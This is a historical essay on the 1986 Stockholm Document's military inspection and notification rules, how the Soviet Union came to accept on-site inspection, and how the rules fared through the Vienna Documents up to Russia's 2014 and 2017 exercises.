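A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a particular area of the other's territory, and it had to give its reasons. The host could dispute the reasons, but the dispute could not prevent or delay the inspection. This is the most important rule in the document's section on verification. Without it, a host could demand better evidence and keep arguing until its troops had gone home, and the other state might have to reveal its intelligence sources to win the argument.

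A state could refuse an inspection only if it would exceed the quota. No state had to accept more than three inspections on its territory in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. An inspection prevented by events beyond anyone's control did not count toward the quota.

A state's allies could use up its quota by inspecting it three times early in the year. An annex to the document addresses this indirectly. It affirms that states may belong to alliances or stay neutral, then commits them not to use those rights to get around the inspection system, "in particular" the limit of three.

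The requesting state had to give the coordinates of the area, the point where its team would enter the country, where the inspection would begin, and whether the team would work from the ground, the air or both. The area could be no larger than that needed for an exercise by an army (a formation of several divisions). The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the inspectors into the country within 36. It then had to ensure they could reach the area without delay. The inspection had to end within 48 hours of their arrival there.

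An inspection team had at most four inspectors and could split in two. Inspectors brought their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and the host state had to give them a way to communicate with each other. They had diplomatic immunity, and officers of the host state went everywhere with them.

Inspectors could travel through and observe the area freely, but they could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft or other places where access was normally restricted. For example, they could count tanks in a field but not those inside a barracks. To stop a host from closing the whole area, the negotiators agreed that places where notifiable activities could take place could not be off limits, except for installations, which had to be as small as possible. Foreign troops in the area were also open to inspection, so American units in West Germany were covered, but bases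 in the United States were not because they were outside the zone.

The most difficult issue was whose aircraft the inspectors would use. The United States preferred planes from neutral countries, because a Soviet pilot might be told to avoid places the inspectors wanted to see. The East insisted on the host's own aircraft, and the final text left the choice to mutual agreement. It also let inspectors choose the flight path, speed and altitude, ask to deviate from the plan to look at something, and check the navigation instruments and the crew's charts to confirm their position. Barry still thought that neutral aircraft would have been more credible.

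After the visit, the inspecting state had to send a report to all the others without delay. The request and the host's reply also went to everyone. The 33 other governments would therefore see whether the inspecting state's suspicion had been reasonable, as well as whether the host had cheated.

### An example from June 1988

Suppose that a country plans an exercise with 18,000 troops, organised in divisions, to start on Wednesday 15 June 1988. It enters the exercise in the calendar that it sends out by 15 November 1987. By 4 May 1988, 42 days before the start, it sends the full notice to the other 34 states and invites observers, because 18,000 is above 17,000. If the invitations go out on that last possible day, replies are due by 25 May. Should every state accept and send two people, 68 observers arrive. (An exercise with 80,000 troops would have needed a communication by 15 December 1986,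 since the states gave themselves an extra month in the first year.)

The exercise begins on time, and the observers find that it matches the notice. Over the following weekend, though, a neighbouring country picks up reports that tanks are unloading at railway stations 150 km from the declared area. It has received no notice of a second exercise. On Monday 20 June at 8 a.m. it requests an inspection. If the host uses all the time it is allowed, and the journey from the border takes six hours, the inspection runs like this:

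| Hours after the request | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 8:00 | The neighbour gives its reasons, the coordinates and the entry point |
| 24 | Tuesday 8:00 | Deadline for the host to agree |
| 36 | Tuesday 20:00 | Deadline for the host to admit the four inspectors |
| 42 | Wednesday 2:00 | The inspectors reach the area, and the 48 hours begin |
| 90 | Friday 2:00 | The inspection ends, and the neighbour prepares its report |

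During the first 42 hours, the host knows which area the inspectors will visit and can send some of the tanks back to barracks, where the inspectors are not allowed to follow. Moving 300 tanks in that time is difficult, and it leaves tracks and loaded railway wagons that satellites may see, but a host could perhaps get the number outside barracks below the threshold.

On Wednesday morning two of the inspectors take off in a helicopter while the other two set out by road. If they count 340 tanks belonging to one division, the host has to explain why it sent no notice. It could say that the division is on alert, but it should then have told everyone when the alert began. If the inspectors find 250 tanks and perhaps 12,000 troops under a separate command, the host has broken no rule, and the neighbour has learned something about how close to the threshold the host will go. If they find empty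 fields, the neighbour may conclude that the reports were wrong, or that the host used its 42 hours to clear the area.

Whatever the result, the neighbour cannot insist on another inspection of this host until January 1989. Other states can request two more between them, if none of them has already requested one.

Alerts are the hardest activity to inspect under this timetable. If a host announces an alert as its troops leave barracks, it can finish the alert within 36 hours, before it has to let any inspectors into the country.

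### The rules of 1975 and 1986 compared

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Political commitment "on a voluntary basis" | Politically binding |
| Zone | Europe, but only a 250 km strip of the Soviet Union and Turkey | All of Europe, as far as the Urals |
| Notice of land exercises | Above 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice of landings and parachute drops | Only if above 25,000 troops | From 3,000 troops |
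| Notice of transfers and concentrations | At each state's discretion | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days |
| Short-notice exercises | Notice as early as possible, whatever the reason | Exception for alerts, with notice when they begin |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | All states, from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops) |
| Annual calendar | None | By 15 November |
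| Very large exercises | No restriction | None above 40,000 troops outside the calendar, and none above 75,000 without notice two calendar years before |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year per host, one from any one state |

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that compliance with the 1975 rules had ranged "from spotty to non-existent". That fairly describes how Warsaw Pact states treated NATO observers after 1979, but not the notices, most of which had arrived on time.

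### Why a few inspections could deter cheating but not reliably detect it

Three 48-hour inspections add up to six days a year. Suppose a large country has 50 areas of the size an inspection can cover and hides an undeclared ten-day exercise in one of them. If other states chose the dates and places of their three inspections at random, they would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding it.

Governments would wait until something looked wrong and then send inspectors to that place, rather than choosing sites at random. The Stockholm Document acknowledges that "national technical means", a state's own ways of monitoring others from outside, chiefly satellites, can play a role in checking compliance. But most of the 35 states had no satellites. Barry correctly called inspection the only form of verification open to all of them, although a state without satellites would need help or luck to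 know where to send its team.

A simple model shows how far this goes. Let *s* be the chance that another state notices a hidden exercise in time, *r* the chance that it asks for an inspection and the quota still allows one, and *c* the chance that the inspectors then find proof. The chance of exposure is

*q* = *s* × *r* × *c*

If *s* is 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6 (figures chosen only for illustration), *q* is 0.24. Roughly three violations in four would escape. As a means of detection, this is poor. But suppose that a government gains *G* from a hidden exercise if it succeeds, and loses *L* if inspectors expose it. Cheating pays on average only if

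(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

With these figures, a government should not try if the loss it expects from exposure is more than about 3.2 times the gain it hopes for. It also has to guess at *s*, because it doesn't know what its rivals' satellites have detected, and a cautious general staff will probably guess high.

The document has no penalties for violations. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that there were two remedies, to inspect and to suspend other obligations under the agreement. Asked what would prevent Moscow from accepting the political consequences of a violation, as it had in 1981, he answered "Nothing", and claimed only that the consequences had become more serious. The embarrassment of a bad report might deter a government from holding a larger exercise than it admits, but it would hardly deter one that has decided on war.

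Against an attacker, inspection lowers *G* instead. An attack under cover of an exercise is worth much less if the victim has mobilised, and either a report of 340 undeclared tanks or a refusal to admit inspectors would give the victim a reason to mobilise. This depends on the inspectors arriving in time. The commission asked Barry how far Soviet troops could get during the 36 hours before inspectors entered. He replied that, judging by Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81, the Soviet Union would need well over 36 hours just to prepare a major move against an allied country. He believed that inspection would help to deter such a move, but not that it would prevent one.

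Lundin is more sceptical. He argues that, with so few inspections, their main value was in giving states confidence that the others intended to comply, rather than in preventing surprise attacks. The two views differ less than they seem to. A government that plans to cheat would rather not let 34 others send inspectors at 36 hours' notice, even if only three times a year in total, so accepting inspections is some evidence of honest intentions. The evidence is weaker if the government expects to hide what matters, which it could do in the closed barracks. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, later reviewed 18 inspections and found that the reports suggested a general will to follow the rules, although he had heard rumours that some inspections had not been conducted in the spirit of the rules.

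## Why did the Soviet Union accept on-site inspection in 1986?

For thirty years Soviet governments treated inspection as a licence to spy. They rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies plan for that reason in 1955, and Kosaka notes that the same objection complicated the talks on the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But in August 1986 the Soviet delegation in Stockholm announced that it could accept foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an agreement, NATO would not sign one without inspection, and the Soviet officers who objected could no longer stop it.

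The officers had a serious reason to object. Lundin quotes a story from Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation. Grinevsky had tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, that exchanging military information would help expose NATO's aggressive policies. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres. Five black arrows ran into West Germany from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and hatching along the frontier marked where the army would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. The army trained for the offensive because it did not mean to wait for an attack, as it had in 1941, and Ogarkov did not want NATO to learn how it trained.

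Grinevsky published this more than twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact. If the gist is right, the map is a good example of the security dilemma. Soviet generals saw its arrows as a way to avoid another 1941, but a West German officer would have seen them as an invasion.

Moscow preferred declarations, which gave away no military secrets. In Stockholm it proposed a treaty on the non-use of force, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, zones free of nuclear and chemical weapons, and limits on military budgets. The no-first-use promise would also have constrained NATO more than the Warsaw Pact, because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. Kosaka calls the Eastern approach "political-declaratory" and the Western one "military-technical", and traces both to the 1950s.

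### The Madrid mandate

The states had agreed on the terms for the Stockholm conference at their Madrid meeting in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Those terms required any new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and applicable to all of Europe as far as the Urals.

These four requirements favoured the West. Most of the Eastern declarations failed the verification requirement before the talks began, because nobody can verify a promise about what a government will do in a future war. The requirement that measures be politically binding ended the "voluntary basis" of 1975. The rule on the zone opened European Russia to the measures, but it covered naval and air activities only where they formed part of activities on land, which excluded independent naval exercises. The Soviet Union and its allies tried to bring these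 back in Stockholm, but NATO refused to discuss them. The mandate therefore protected Western secrecy too, since, as Lundin points out, the United States wanted its fleets to be unpredictable.

The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection because it was mainly interested in the disarmament talks that might follow. France had proposed a conference in two stages, with confidence-building first and disarmament second. According to the US State Department, Moscow had sought an all-European security arrangement since 1954.

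The mandate did not settle whether CSBMs required on-site inspection, however. It called for "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", and a government could argue that satellites were adequate. In spring 1986, according to Barry's written answers to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Gorbachev had recently suggested that he might accept on-site inspection. But his negotiators said that he meant for arms control and disarmament agreements, and that inspection was not appropriate for CSBMs.

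### Eighteen months of deadlock

The conference opened on 17 January 1984, when all other East–West arms talks had stopped over NATO's deployment of new nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, used his opening speech to attack the United States. A week later NATO proposed six measures:

- an exchange of information on the organisation and location of forces
- annual forecasts of notifiable activities
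- 45 days' notice of exercises, at much lower thresholds than in 1975
- observers at every notified activity
- on-site inspection
- better means of communication between governments

For the next eighteen months the delegations argued about whether the conference should adopt declarations or practical measures. According to Lundin, Grinevsky's instructions were to muddle through and keep the conference going. Delegates from East and West could hardly talk to each other outside the formal sessions.

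A procedural agreement ended this argument in 1985, and the conference split into working groups at the end of the year. The agreement left out the nuclear-free zones, the chemical ban and the military budgets, and the East kept only its proposal on non-use of force. In November Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Geneva for their first summit. Kosaka observes that Stockholm was the only arms control negotiation in which their joint statement noted progress.

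In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Soviet diplomacy did not change to match such announcements.

### The last five weeks

In the final session, which began on 19 August 1986, Grinevsky told the delegates, "We could . . . agree to the conduct of on-site inspections," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. At the end of the month Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff, came to Stockholm to confirm the offer. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as first deputy minister of defence, and then gave a press conference in uniform. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks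 Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

Under Akhromeyev's narrow terms, the Soviet Union would accept two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, and none over restricted military areas. NATO asked for five a year, and the two sides were also far apart on observers.

| | Soviet position | NATO position | Stockholm Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a state must accept each year | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Aircraft for inspections | The host's | A neutral country's | "By mutual agreement" |
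| Observers compulsory from | 18,000 troops | 6,000 troops | 17,000 troops |

NATO got inspection itself, but the details in this table ended much closer to what Moscow wanted.

The dispute over whose aircraft inspectors would use lasted longest. The United States first wanted inspectors to use their own. NATO's compromise was to use planes from a neutral country such as Sweden, Austria or Switzerland, which would have carried navigators from both the Soviet air force and the inspecting state. Western diplomats feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

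Eleven days before the deadline, the Soviet delegation said that Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov of the General Staff, had gone back to Moscow for urgent consultations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*, Western diplomats expected them to return with permission to make the last concessions, while Warsaw Pact delegates said Moscow had already gone as far as it could.

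On 17 September the New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to accept inspection in Soviet aircraft. Barry told Congress that the leak had an immediate and visible effect on the other side, but he did not think it was decisive, because Eastern delegates had hardened their position a couple of days earlier. He believed they planned to refuse to draft anything on neutral aircraft until the last day, when the proposal would lapse for lack of time. The compromise was to choose aircraft "by mutual agreement". This wording let each side claim it had not given in, but the host state could insist on its own aircraft by withholding agreement to any other. Barry described the result to Congress as a system of using the inspected state's planes.

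### The neutral countries

Sweden hosted the conference and did most of the mediating, together with Austria, Finland and Switzerland. The four countries arranged contacts between the alliances, including between the American and Soviet delegations. Yugoslavia, a leading member of the same neutral and non-aligned group, showed little interest in CSBMs or in openness generally.

The neutral and non-aligned group also drafted proposals, one of which probably shaped the rules on very large exercises. It would have limited any exercise to five times the notification threshold in size and 17 days in length. At the threshold of 13,000 troops that the conference later chose, the size limit would have been 65,000. NATO refused because the limits, like the cap Moscow had proposed at Belgrade, would have fallen almost entirely on its own exercises. But Barry told the commission that an annual forecast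 could also restrain unscheduled activities, and that Washington was looking for ways to strengthen it.

Lundin had meanwhile toured the participating states proposing a different idea, a "bonus system" under which a state could hold a larger exercise if it gave more notice. Western governments turned this down because they wanted to hold large alert exercises, which are by definition unannounced.

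The Stockholm Document combines the two ideas by setting no ceiling on exercises but requiring the earliest notice for the largest ones. The neutral countries got a real restraint on large exercises, and NATO could still hold them if it planned ahead. Lundin does not claim the rule as his own, so the link is an inference from the close resemblance.

The neutral countries also proposed a standing body in which states could consult one another, but it was not adopted. Some NATO governments had supported it only because they thought it would make inspection easier for Moscow to accept. Once Moscow accepted inspection without it, even the neutral countries lost interest.

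### Why Moscow changed its mind

Barry credited the Soviet concession to NATO's unity. The alliance had insisted on inspection since January 1984, and he had made clear he would rather go home with nothing than sign a "mini-package" of trivial measures. He thought the Soviet side believed him after the United States blocked agreement at another CSCE meeting, in Bern, in 1986. His account explains why Moscow had to concede inspection rather than something easier, but it explains the timing less well, since NATO had made the same demand for 31 months with no result.

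The main change was in Moscow. Gorbachev became General Secretary in March 1985, 17 months before Grinevsky's announcement, so his arrival alone was not enough. According to Hotta, Gromyko at first still ran foreign policy much as before. His successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, had no diplomatic experience, listened to his colleagues and gave negotiators more freedom. Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the diplomat in Stockholm then pushed the decision through over the objections of the KGB and the armed forces. Hotta rejects the view that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was decisive.

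Soviet leaders had practical reasons to want an agreement by September. The next CSCE review meeting was about to open in Vienna, where the Soviet Union hoped to win a conference on disarmament in Europe. An American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow knew it would not get one without a result in Stockholm first. Shevardnadze was also due in Washington on 19 September, the day of the deadline, to discuss a second summit.

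Barry had made the same argument months before the Soviet shift. In his answers to the commission that spring, he wrote that the Soviet Union wanted the conference to continue, really wanted an agreement, and would eventually accept inspection. His argument deserves more weight than explanations offered afterward, although he had an obvious interest in sounding confident.

The new Soviet leadership had to overrule the armed forces. Lundin writes that it gave them "harsh instructions" in 1986 to accept CSBMs, and inspection in particular. This fits with *Gorbachev and the Military*, a 1987 CIA assessment, which describes a steady tightening of party control over the military. Gorbachev kept senior officers away from his predecessor Konstantin Chernenko's funeral. He also made the defence minister only a candidate member of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, though the two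 previous ministers had been full members. Sending Akhromeyev to Stockholm may also have been a way to control the military, since the army could hardly disown a concession that its own chief had announced.

Still, Akhromeyev was more than a defeated opponent. His General Staff had drafted the nuclear abolition plan that Gorbachev announced in January. Hotta also describes a "quiet war" between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff that led to much improvisation, which suggests that the officers kept some influence over the terms.

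Those terms limited what the army could lose. Inspections were few and military installations were closed to inspectors, so they would not see Ogarkov's map. This low exposure probably explains why the General Staff could accept the decision, but it cannot explain why Moscow gave up a principle it had defended since the 1950s, because refusing inspection altogether would have exposed even less.

The text on the non-use of force, an apparent Western concession, is unlikely to be why Moscow opened its territory to inspectors. Moscow had asked for a treaty but received a restatement of existing promises in a document that was not legally binding. Western negotiators then filled the text with human rights, terrorism and language against the Brezhnev doctrine. Barry said that the East lost interest in it as this went on. He was describing his own success, but the published text supports his account.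 The text did allow Soviet diplomats to say that the document was not wholly Western.

### Was this the first on-site inspection?

The Soviet Union had already accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military activity on the continent and lets observers from the main parties enter any station there at any time. Kosaka's claim that the Stockholm Document introduced on-site inspection into arms control agreements for the first time is therefore too broad. The treaty's inspection right is stronger than any in the Stockholm Document, but the Soviet Union had research stations in Antarctica and no armies there.

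The Soviet Union had also admitted other foreign inspectors before the Stockholm inspectors arrived. In August 1985 it agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civil nuclear plants. Moscow chose the plants, and American officials complained that they were the least sensitive ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Nuclear Plant Checks; U.S. Cautiously Welcomes Offer*.

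Reagan made a narrower claim on the day of the agreement. He called it the first East–West accord in which the Soviet Union had agreed to inspection of military activities on its territory (Reagan Library, 1986). That claim is accurate, and the inspections were also mandatory, with other states choosing where they took place. Reagan also said that verifying cuts in forces would require very different provisions.

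In December 1987 the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to destroy a whole class of missiles. The treaty let inspectors enter missile bases, the kind of installation that the Stockholm Document had kept closed. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had already called mandatory inspection a precedent for the nuclear talks, and Kosaka thinks that the Stockholm agreement paved the way for the treaty. It did remove an objection of principle. But the same Soviet leaders made both decisions within sixteen months, and they might have accepted missile inspections without Stockholm. Lundin warns against confident claims about cause and effect in these years, and suggests that an agreement on inspection can be a result of political change as well as a first step towards it.

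## Did the measures make Europe safer, and why did they not stop the war in Ukraine?

Both alliances complied well with the Stockholm rules from 1987 to 1990, and inspections became routine within about three years. It is harder to say whether this made Europe safer, because the Cold War was ending at the same time for other reasons. The rules did not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They required Russia to explain what its troops were doing, but gave no one the power to make it answer or withdraw them.

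### Practice from 1987 to 1990

The first exercise under the new rules took place in western Czechoslovakia, near the West German border, in early February 1987. At least a dozen Western observers watched it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987). Warsaw Pact governments had announced 31 other exercises for that year, 18 of them in the Soviet Union. They had announced 11 in the three and a half years after Helsinki. Much of the increase came from the lower thresholds and wider zone.

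Not all of these exercises went ahead as planned. Lachowski adjusts his count for exercises that states cancelled, merged or scaled back:

| Notifiable exercises | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 48 | 39 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Warsaw Pact | 25 | 22 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| NATO | 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral and non-aligned | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The total fell by almost four-fifths between 1987 and 1990. Exercises also became smaller, and those below the notification threshold were not counted. Lachowski attributes the decline to lower tension, smaller armies and budgets, new military doctrines, and concern about damage to the countryside. Staffs also trained more often with computer simulations, which need few soldiers in the field. He does not list the duty to give notice among the causes.

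In 1987, eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO exercises were large enough to require observers, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1988). Newspaper reports that November gave the two figures the other way round, with a NATO exercise still in progress. A West German officer at NATO headquarters said the observers' visits had taught the alliance little it didn't already know about Warsaw Pact forces. He cared more that the hosts had kept to the terms without arguments.

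The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reports his remarks and describes how the hosts behaved. The Polish army was the most cooperative. The Soviet army followed the accord's text strictly, pointing out command posts but letting nobody inside. NATO let its visitors into command posts for map briefings, but not into communications installations. West German officers also noticed that Warsaw Pact units kept to a fixed plan throughout, whereas NATO expected unit commanders to make their own tactical decisions, a difference that would have been hard to detect by satellite.

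Some of the Eastern officers had never been to a Western country. Lundin remembers that at one exercise, an East German colonel asked a soldier on a West German tank where he came from. The soldier said, "From over there," meaning East Germany, and nobody spoke.

### The first inspections

In 1987, the United States made the first inspection on Soviet territory, near Minsk. Moscow had announced an exercise with 15,000 troops, which required notice but no observers. American intelligence had identified parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division and suspected that the real number was higher. The Soviet authorities agreed to the inspection almost at once. Four American officers flew in on a US aircraft, which picked up a Soviet navigator on the way. Over two days, they covered about 20 square miles in Soviet jeeps and helicopters and concluded that the exercise was as Moscow had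 described it.

The Los Angeles Times dates the inspection to the end of September, but *L'inspection sur place, ou la transparence des relations internationales* (Remacle, 1988) dates it to the end of August. August is more likely because Remacle gives a consistent sequence for the year, with a British inspection in East Germany in September and a Soviet one in Turkey in October. The newspaper also wrongly placed Minsk, the capital of Soviet Byelorussia, in "the western Ukraine".

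Inspections then became more frequent. By late April 1988, according to Hansard, the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. Six of these nine inspections took place in the first four months of 1988. The British government had found no evidence of non-compliance. SIPRI (1989), the yearbook of a Swedish peace research institute, judged that states had observed the rules "much better" than one might have expected, including those on short-notice inspections. In December 1990 a British minister called inspections "a routine and regular part" of the agreement (Hansard (1990)).

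States had minor disputes in these years over what a notice had to contain and how hosts should treat observers, and they settled most of them by talking or by revising the rules in the next document. The Soviet Union behaved worse on a matter the Stockholm rules did not cover. In 1989–90, while negotiating large cuts in its forces in Europe, it moved great quantities of heavy weapons east of the Urals, where the coming limits would not apply.

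The inspection system also left a gap in Eastern Europe, because the Warsaw Pact countries had declared at Stockholm that they would not inspect one another. Poland, the target of Soviet military pressure in 1980–81, had therefore agreed not to inspect the army most likely to threaten it. Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland ended this arrangement in November 1990 by declaring that they could inspect any participating state and would accept inspection by any of them.

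### Did the measures help to end the Cold War?

Kosaka argues most directly that the measures made Europe safer. Both superpowers sent their foreign ministers to the opening of the Stockholm conference in January 1984, when no other East–West arms talks were running, and the two ministers met outside the formal sessions. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that both sides were looking for a way out of a dangerous impasse. On this account, negotiating about the measures helped to calm a crisis before anyone had agreed on them. Relations were then close to their worst, so good relations cannot explain why the conference took place.

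Lachowski and Rotfeld, in *Success or Failure?*, compare the measures with separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe, which the same two alliances held in the same years. The troop talks "fizzled out", while the measures survived, grew stricter and opened the way to more substantial agreements. This is evidence that the measures did more than reflect the political mood, which should have affected both negotiations alike. But the measures may have fared better only because giving notice of an exercise is easier for a government than disbanding a division.

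Lachowski, writing alone two years later, was more doubtful. He thought it debatable whether the measures led directly to the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces, and mainly credited political change in the Soviet Union and the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Lundin adds that states carried out much of the disarmament after the Cold War unilaterally. He also found that very few analysts could show they had known before 1989 where events were heading, which is a reason to distrust tidy explanations made afterwards.

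The biggest single reassurance of these years was Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations in December 1988 that he would withdraw about half of the Soviet tanks stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The decision owed nothing to a notification rule, and according to SIPRI it was not quite in line with Marshal Akhromeyev's public advice. NATO had feared a surprise attack largely because of those tanks, which notice of exercises had made easier to watch but had not reduced in number.

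Separating the two explanations requires periods when the rules and the political relationship should have had opposite effects. In 1980–81 the relationship was bad, and the measures had almost no effect on how the Soviet army behaved around Poland, but the rules then were the weak ones of 1975. The years after 2000 are a better test, because the rules were much stricter by then and relations between Russia and the West were getting worse. If inspections and data exchanges created trust by themselves, a decade or two of them should have slowed the decline. There is little sign that they did, although nobody can observe how fast relations would have worsened without them.

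There is better evidence for a smaller effect. A year after the Soviet exercise Kavkaz, American analysts still did not know how large it had been. In 1987 they had a similar doubt about the exercise near Minsk, and four officers resolved it with a two-day inspection. The measures evidently could remove a fear about a particular exercise, and they gave the negotiators of later treaties a tested routine for receiving inspectors. Claims that the measures ended the confrontation go well beyond this evidence, and the change in Soviet policy fits the timing better.

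### What the Vienna Documents added

The CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document on 17 November 1990. It kept the Stockholm measures and added new ones. The states revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.

| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Annual exchange of data on forces, evaluation visits, consultation on unusual military activities, a communications network |
| 1992 | Lower thresholds, limits on the number of large exercises |
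| 1994 | Armoured combat vehicles and artillery also count towards the thresholds |
| 1999 | Tighter limits on large exercises, multinational inspection teams |
| 2011 | Mainly procedural changes, with the thresholds left as they were |

In the data exchange, each state told the others every year how its forces were organised, where units were based in peacetime, and which major weapons it planned to deploy. NATO had sought this information at Stockholm without success. To check it, other states could make evaluation visits to units at their bases, where inspectors under the 1986 rules could not go. A visit had to fit into one working day and last no more than 12 hours, according to Hansard's *Armament Sites*. A state had to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reported, up to 15 visits. The Soviet Union, Sweden and Switzerland, whose plans relied on calling up reserves, complained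 that the new rules would put them at a disadvantage.

A ministerial answer in Hansard (1997) lists seven evaluation visits to Britain in five years but only one inspection, in March 1994, when Russian officers watched a commando brigade exercise in Scotland.

Consultation on unusual military activities was the most important addition for handling a crisis, and it addressed the weakness that the Polish crisis had exposed. It applied to militarily significant activities outside a unit's normal peacetime location, whatever the number of troops. A worried state could demand an explanation, and the other state had to reply within 48 hours. If the reply did not satisfy the worried state, it could call a meeting with the other state or with all the participating states.

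The 1992 Vienna Document lowered the threshold for notice of an exercise to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and the threshold for observers to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also limited each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops every two years, which the 1999 edition changed to every three years. NATO had refused this sort of ceiling in the 1970s and 1980s, and by the time it agreed, hardly any state held exercises that large.

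Armies shrank faster than the thresholds for notifying exercises, so in 2001 only one exercise in the whole zone was large enough to require notice. East European and neutral governments wanted lower thresholds, but NATO countries replied that these would interfere with everyday training. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the notification threshold to 5,000 troops, but this failed, as did a proposal to make every state give notice of its largest exercise, however small. Russia asked for rules on naval exercises but did not get them, mainly because the United States objected.

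From 1994 the text no longer required a state to doubt another's compliance before requesting an inspection, so governments began to use inspections as ordinary visits. They tended to use up the quotas in the first months of the year, so a state that became suspicious in the autumn might find that the country it feared had already received its three inspections.

Two treaties completed the system. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, set legally binding limits on the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, from Vancouver to Vladivostok, much as Eisenhower had proposed in 1955.

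### How the rules fared in the wars of the 1990s

On 27 June 1991, Austria, with Italy's support, became the first state to demand an explanation of unusual military activities. Two days earlier, Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and the Yugoslav government had ordered its army to take control of their borders. Yugoslavia answered within the 48-hour limit. Austria found the answer unsatisfactory and called a meeting, where participants demanded on 1 July a ceasefire and the return of all troops to barracks. The procedure worked as written, but the war continued. The CSCE took decisions by consensus, so the Yugoslav government could block any resolution it disliked.

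Russia gave no notice when it sent its army into Chechnya in December 1994. Its diplomats argued that the rules did not apply to a domestic crisis and that press coverage had made the operation transparent enough. The other states rejected both arguments, and Russia eventually conceded that the measures were relevant. During the second Chechen war, which began in 1999, Russia did report that its forces had exceeded some thresholds, and in June 2000 it took representatives of 22 states to see two of its divisions in the region.

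Western governments also found the rules inconvenient in wartime. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Russia sent inspectors to Macedonia and Albania, where NATO troops had gathered. Russia complained that its inspectors could not see every place where the troops were stationed and that American commanders refused to brief them. Washington feared that Moscow would pass what it learned to Belgrade. German and British commanders in Macedonia did brief the inspectors, and Germany found the American argument unconvincing. During the same campaign, NATO let Russia inspect Aviano in Italy, the main air base for the bombing, under the CFE Treaty.

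Belarus demanded that seven states explain the Kosovo campaign. Britain, Italy and Macedonia missed the 48-hour deadline for replying, and Bosnia never replied. Uzbekistan twice turned away American inspectors in 2000, once saying it could not organise the visit in time and once for lack of money. None of these states was about to invade a neighbour, and by 2000 governments had learned that a late reply or a refused inspection could have many explanations.

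### Ways round the rules

Russia and Belarus held the Zapad-2017 exercise from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to admit observers from every participating state. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, had said beforehand that more than 100,000 would take part, and later Western estimates were mostly between about 40,000 and 100,000.

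The estimates differed so much partly because Russia's Northern Fleet, airborne forces, air force and National Guard all held exercises at about the same time, some of them hundreds of kilometres from the declared areas. The 1986 wording still allowed Russia to present these as separate activities, each under its own command and none large enough to require observers. Western analysts who believed that one headquarters was running them all added the numbers together.

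So the total is uncertain, and at least some of the dispute was about what to count. Belarus chose to invite observers from neighbouring countries to its part of the exercise, but they could not judge what was happening in Russia. Many commentators had predicted that summer that Russian troops would stay in Belarus afterwards, but the troops went home.

The exception for alerts, which the West had requested in 1986, gave Russia even more freedom. Russia revived large snap exercises in 2013, and on 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered one in western and central Russia. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said it involved 150,000 troops, more than eleven times the observation threshold. The next day, armed men seized the parliament building in Crimea. While Western governments watched the exercise on Ukraine's northern and eastern borders, Russian soldiers without insignia took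 control of Crimea, in the south. Russia annexed it in March.

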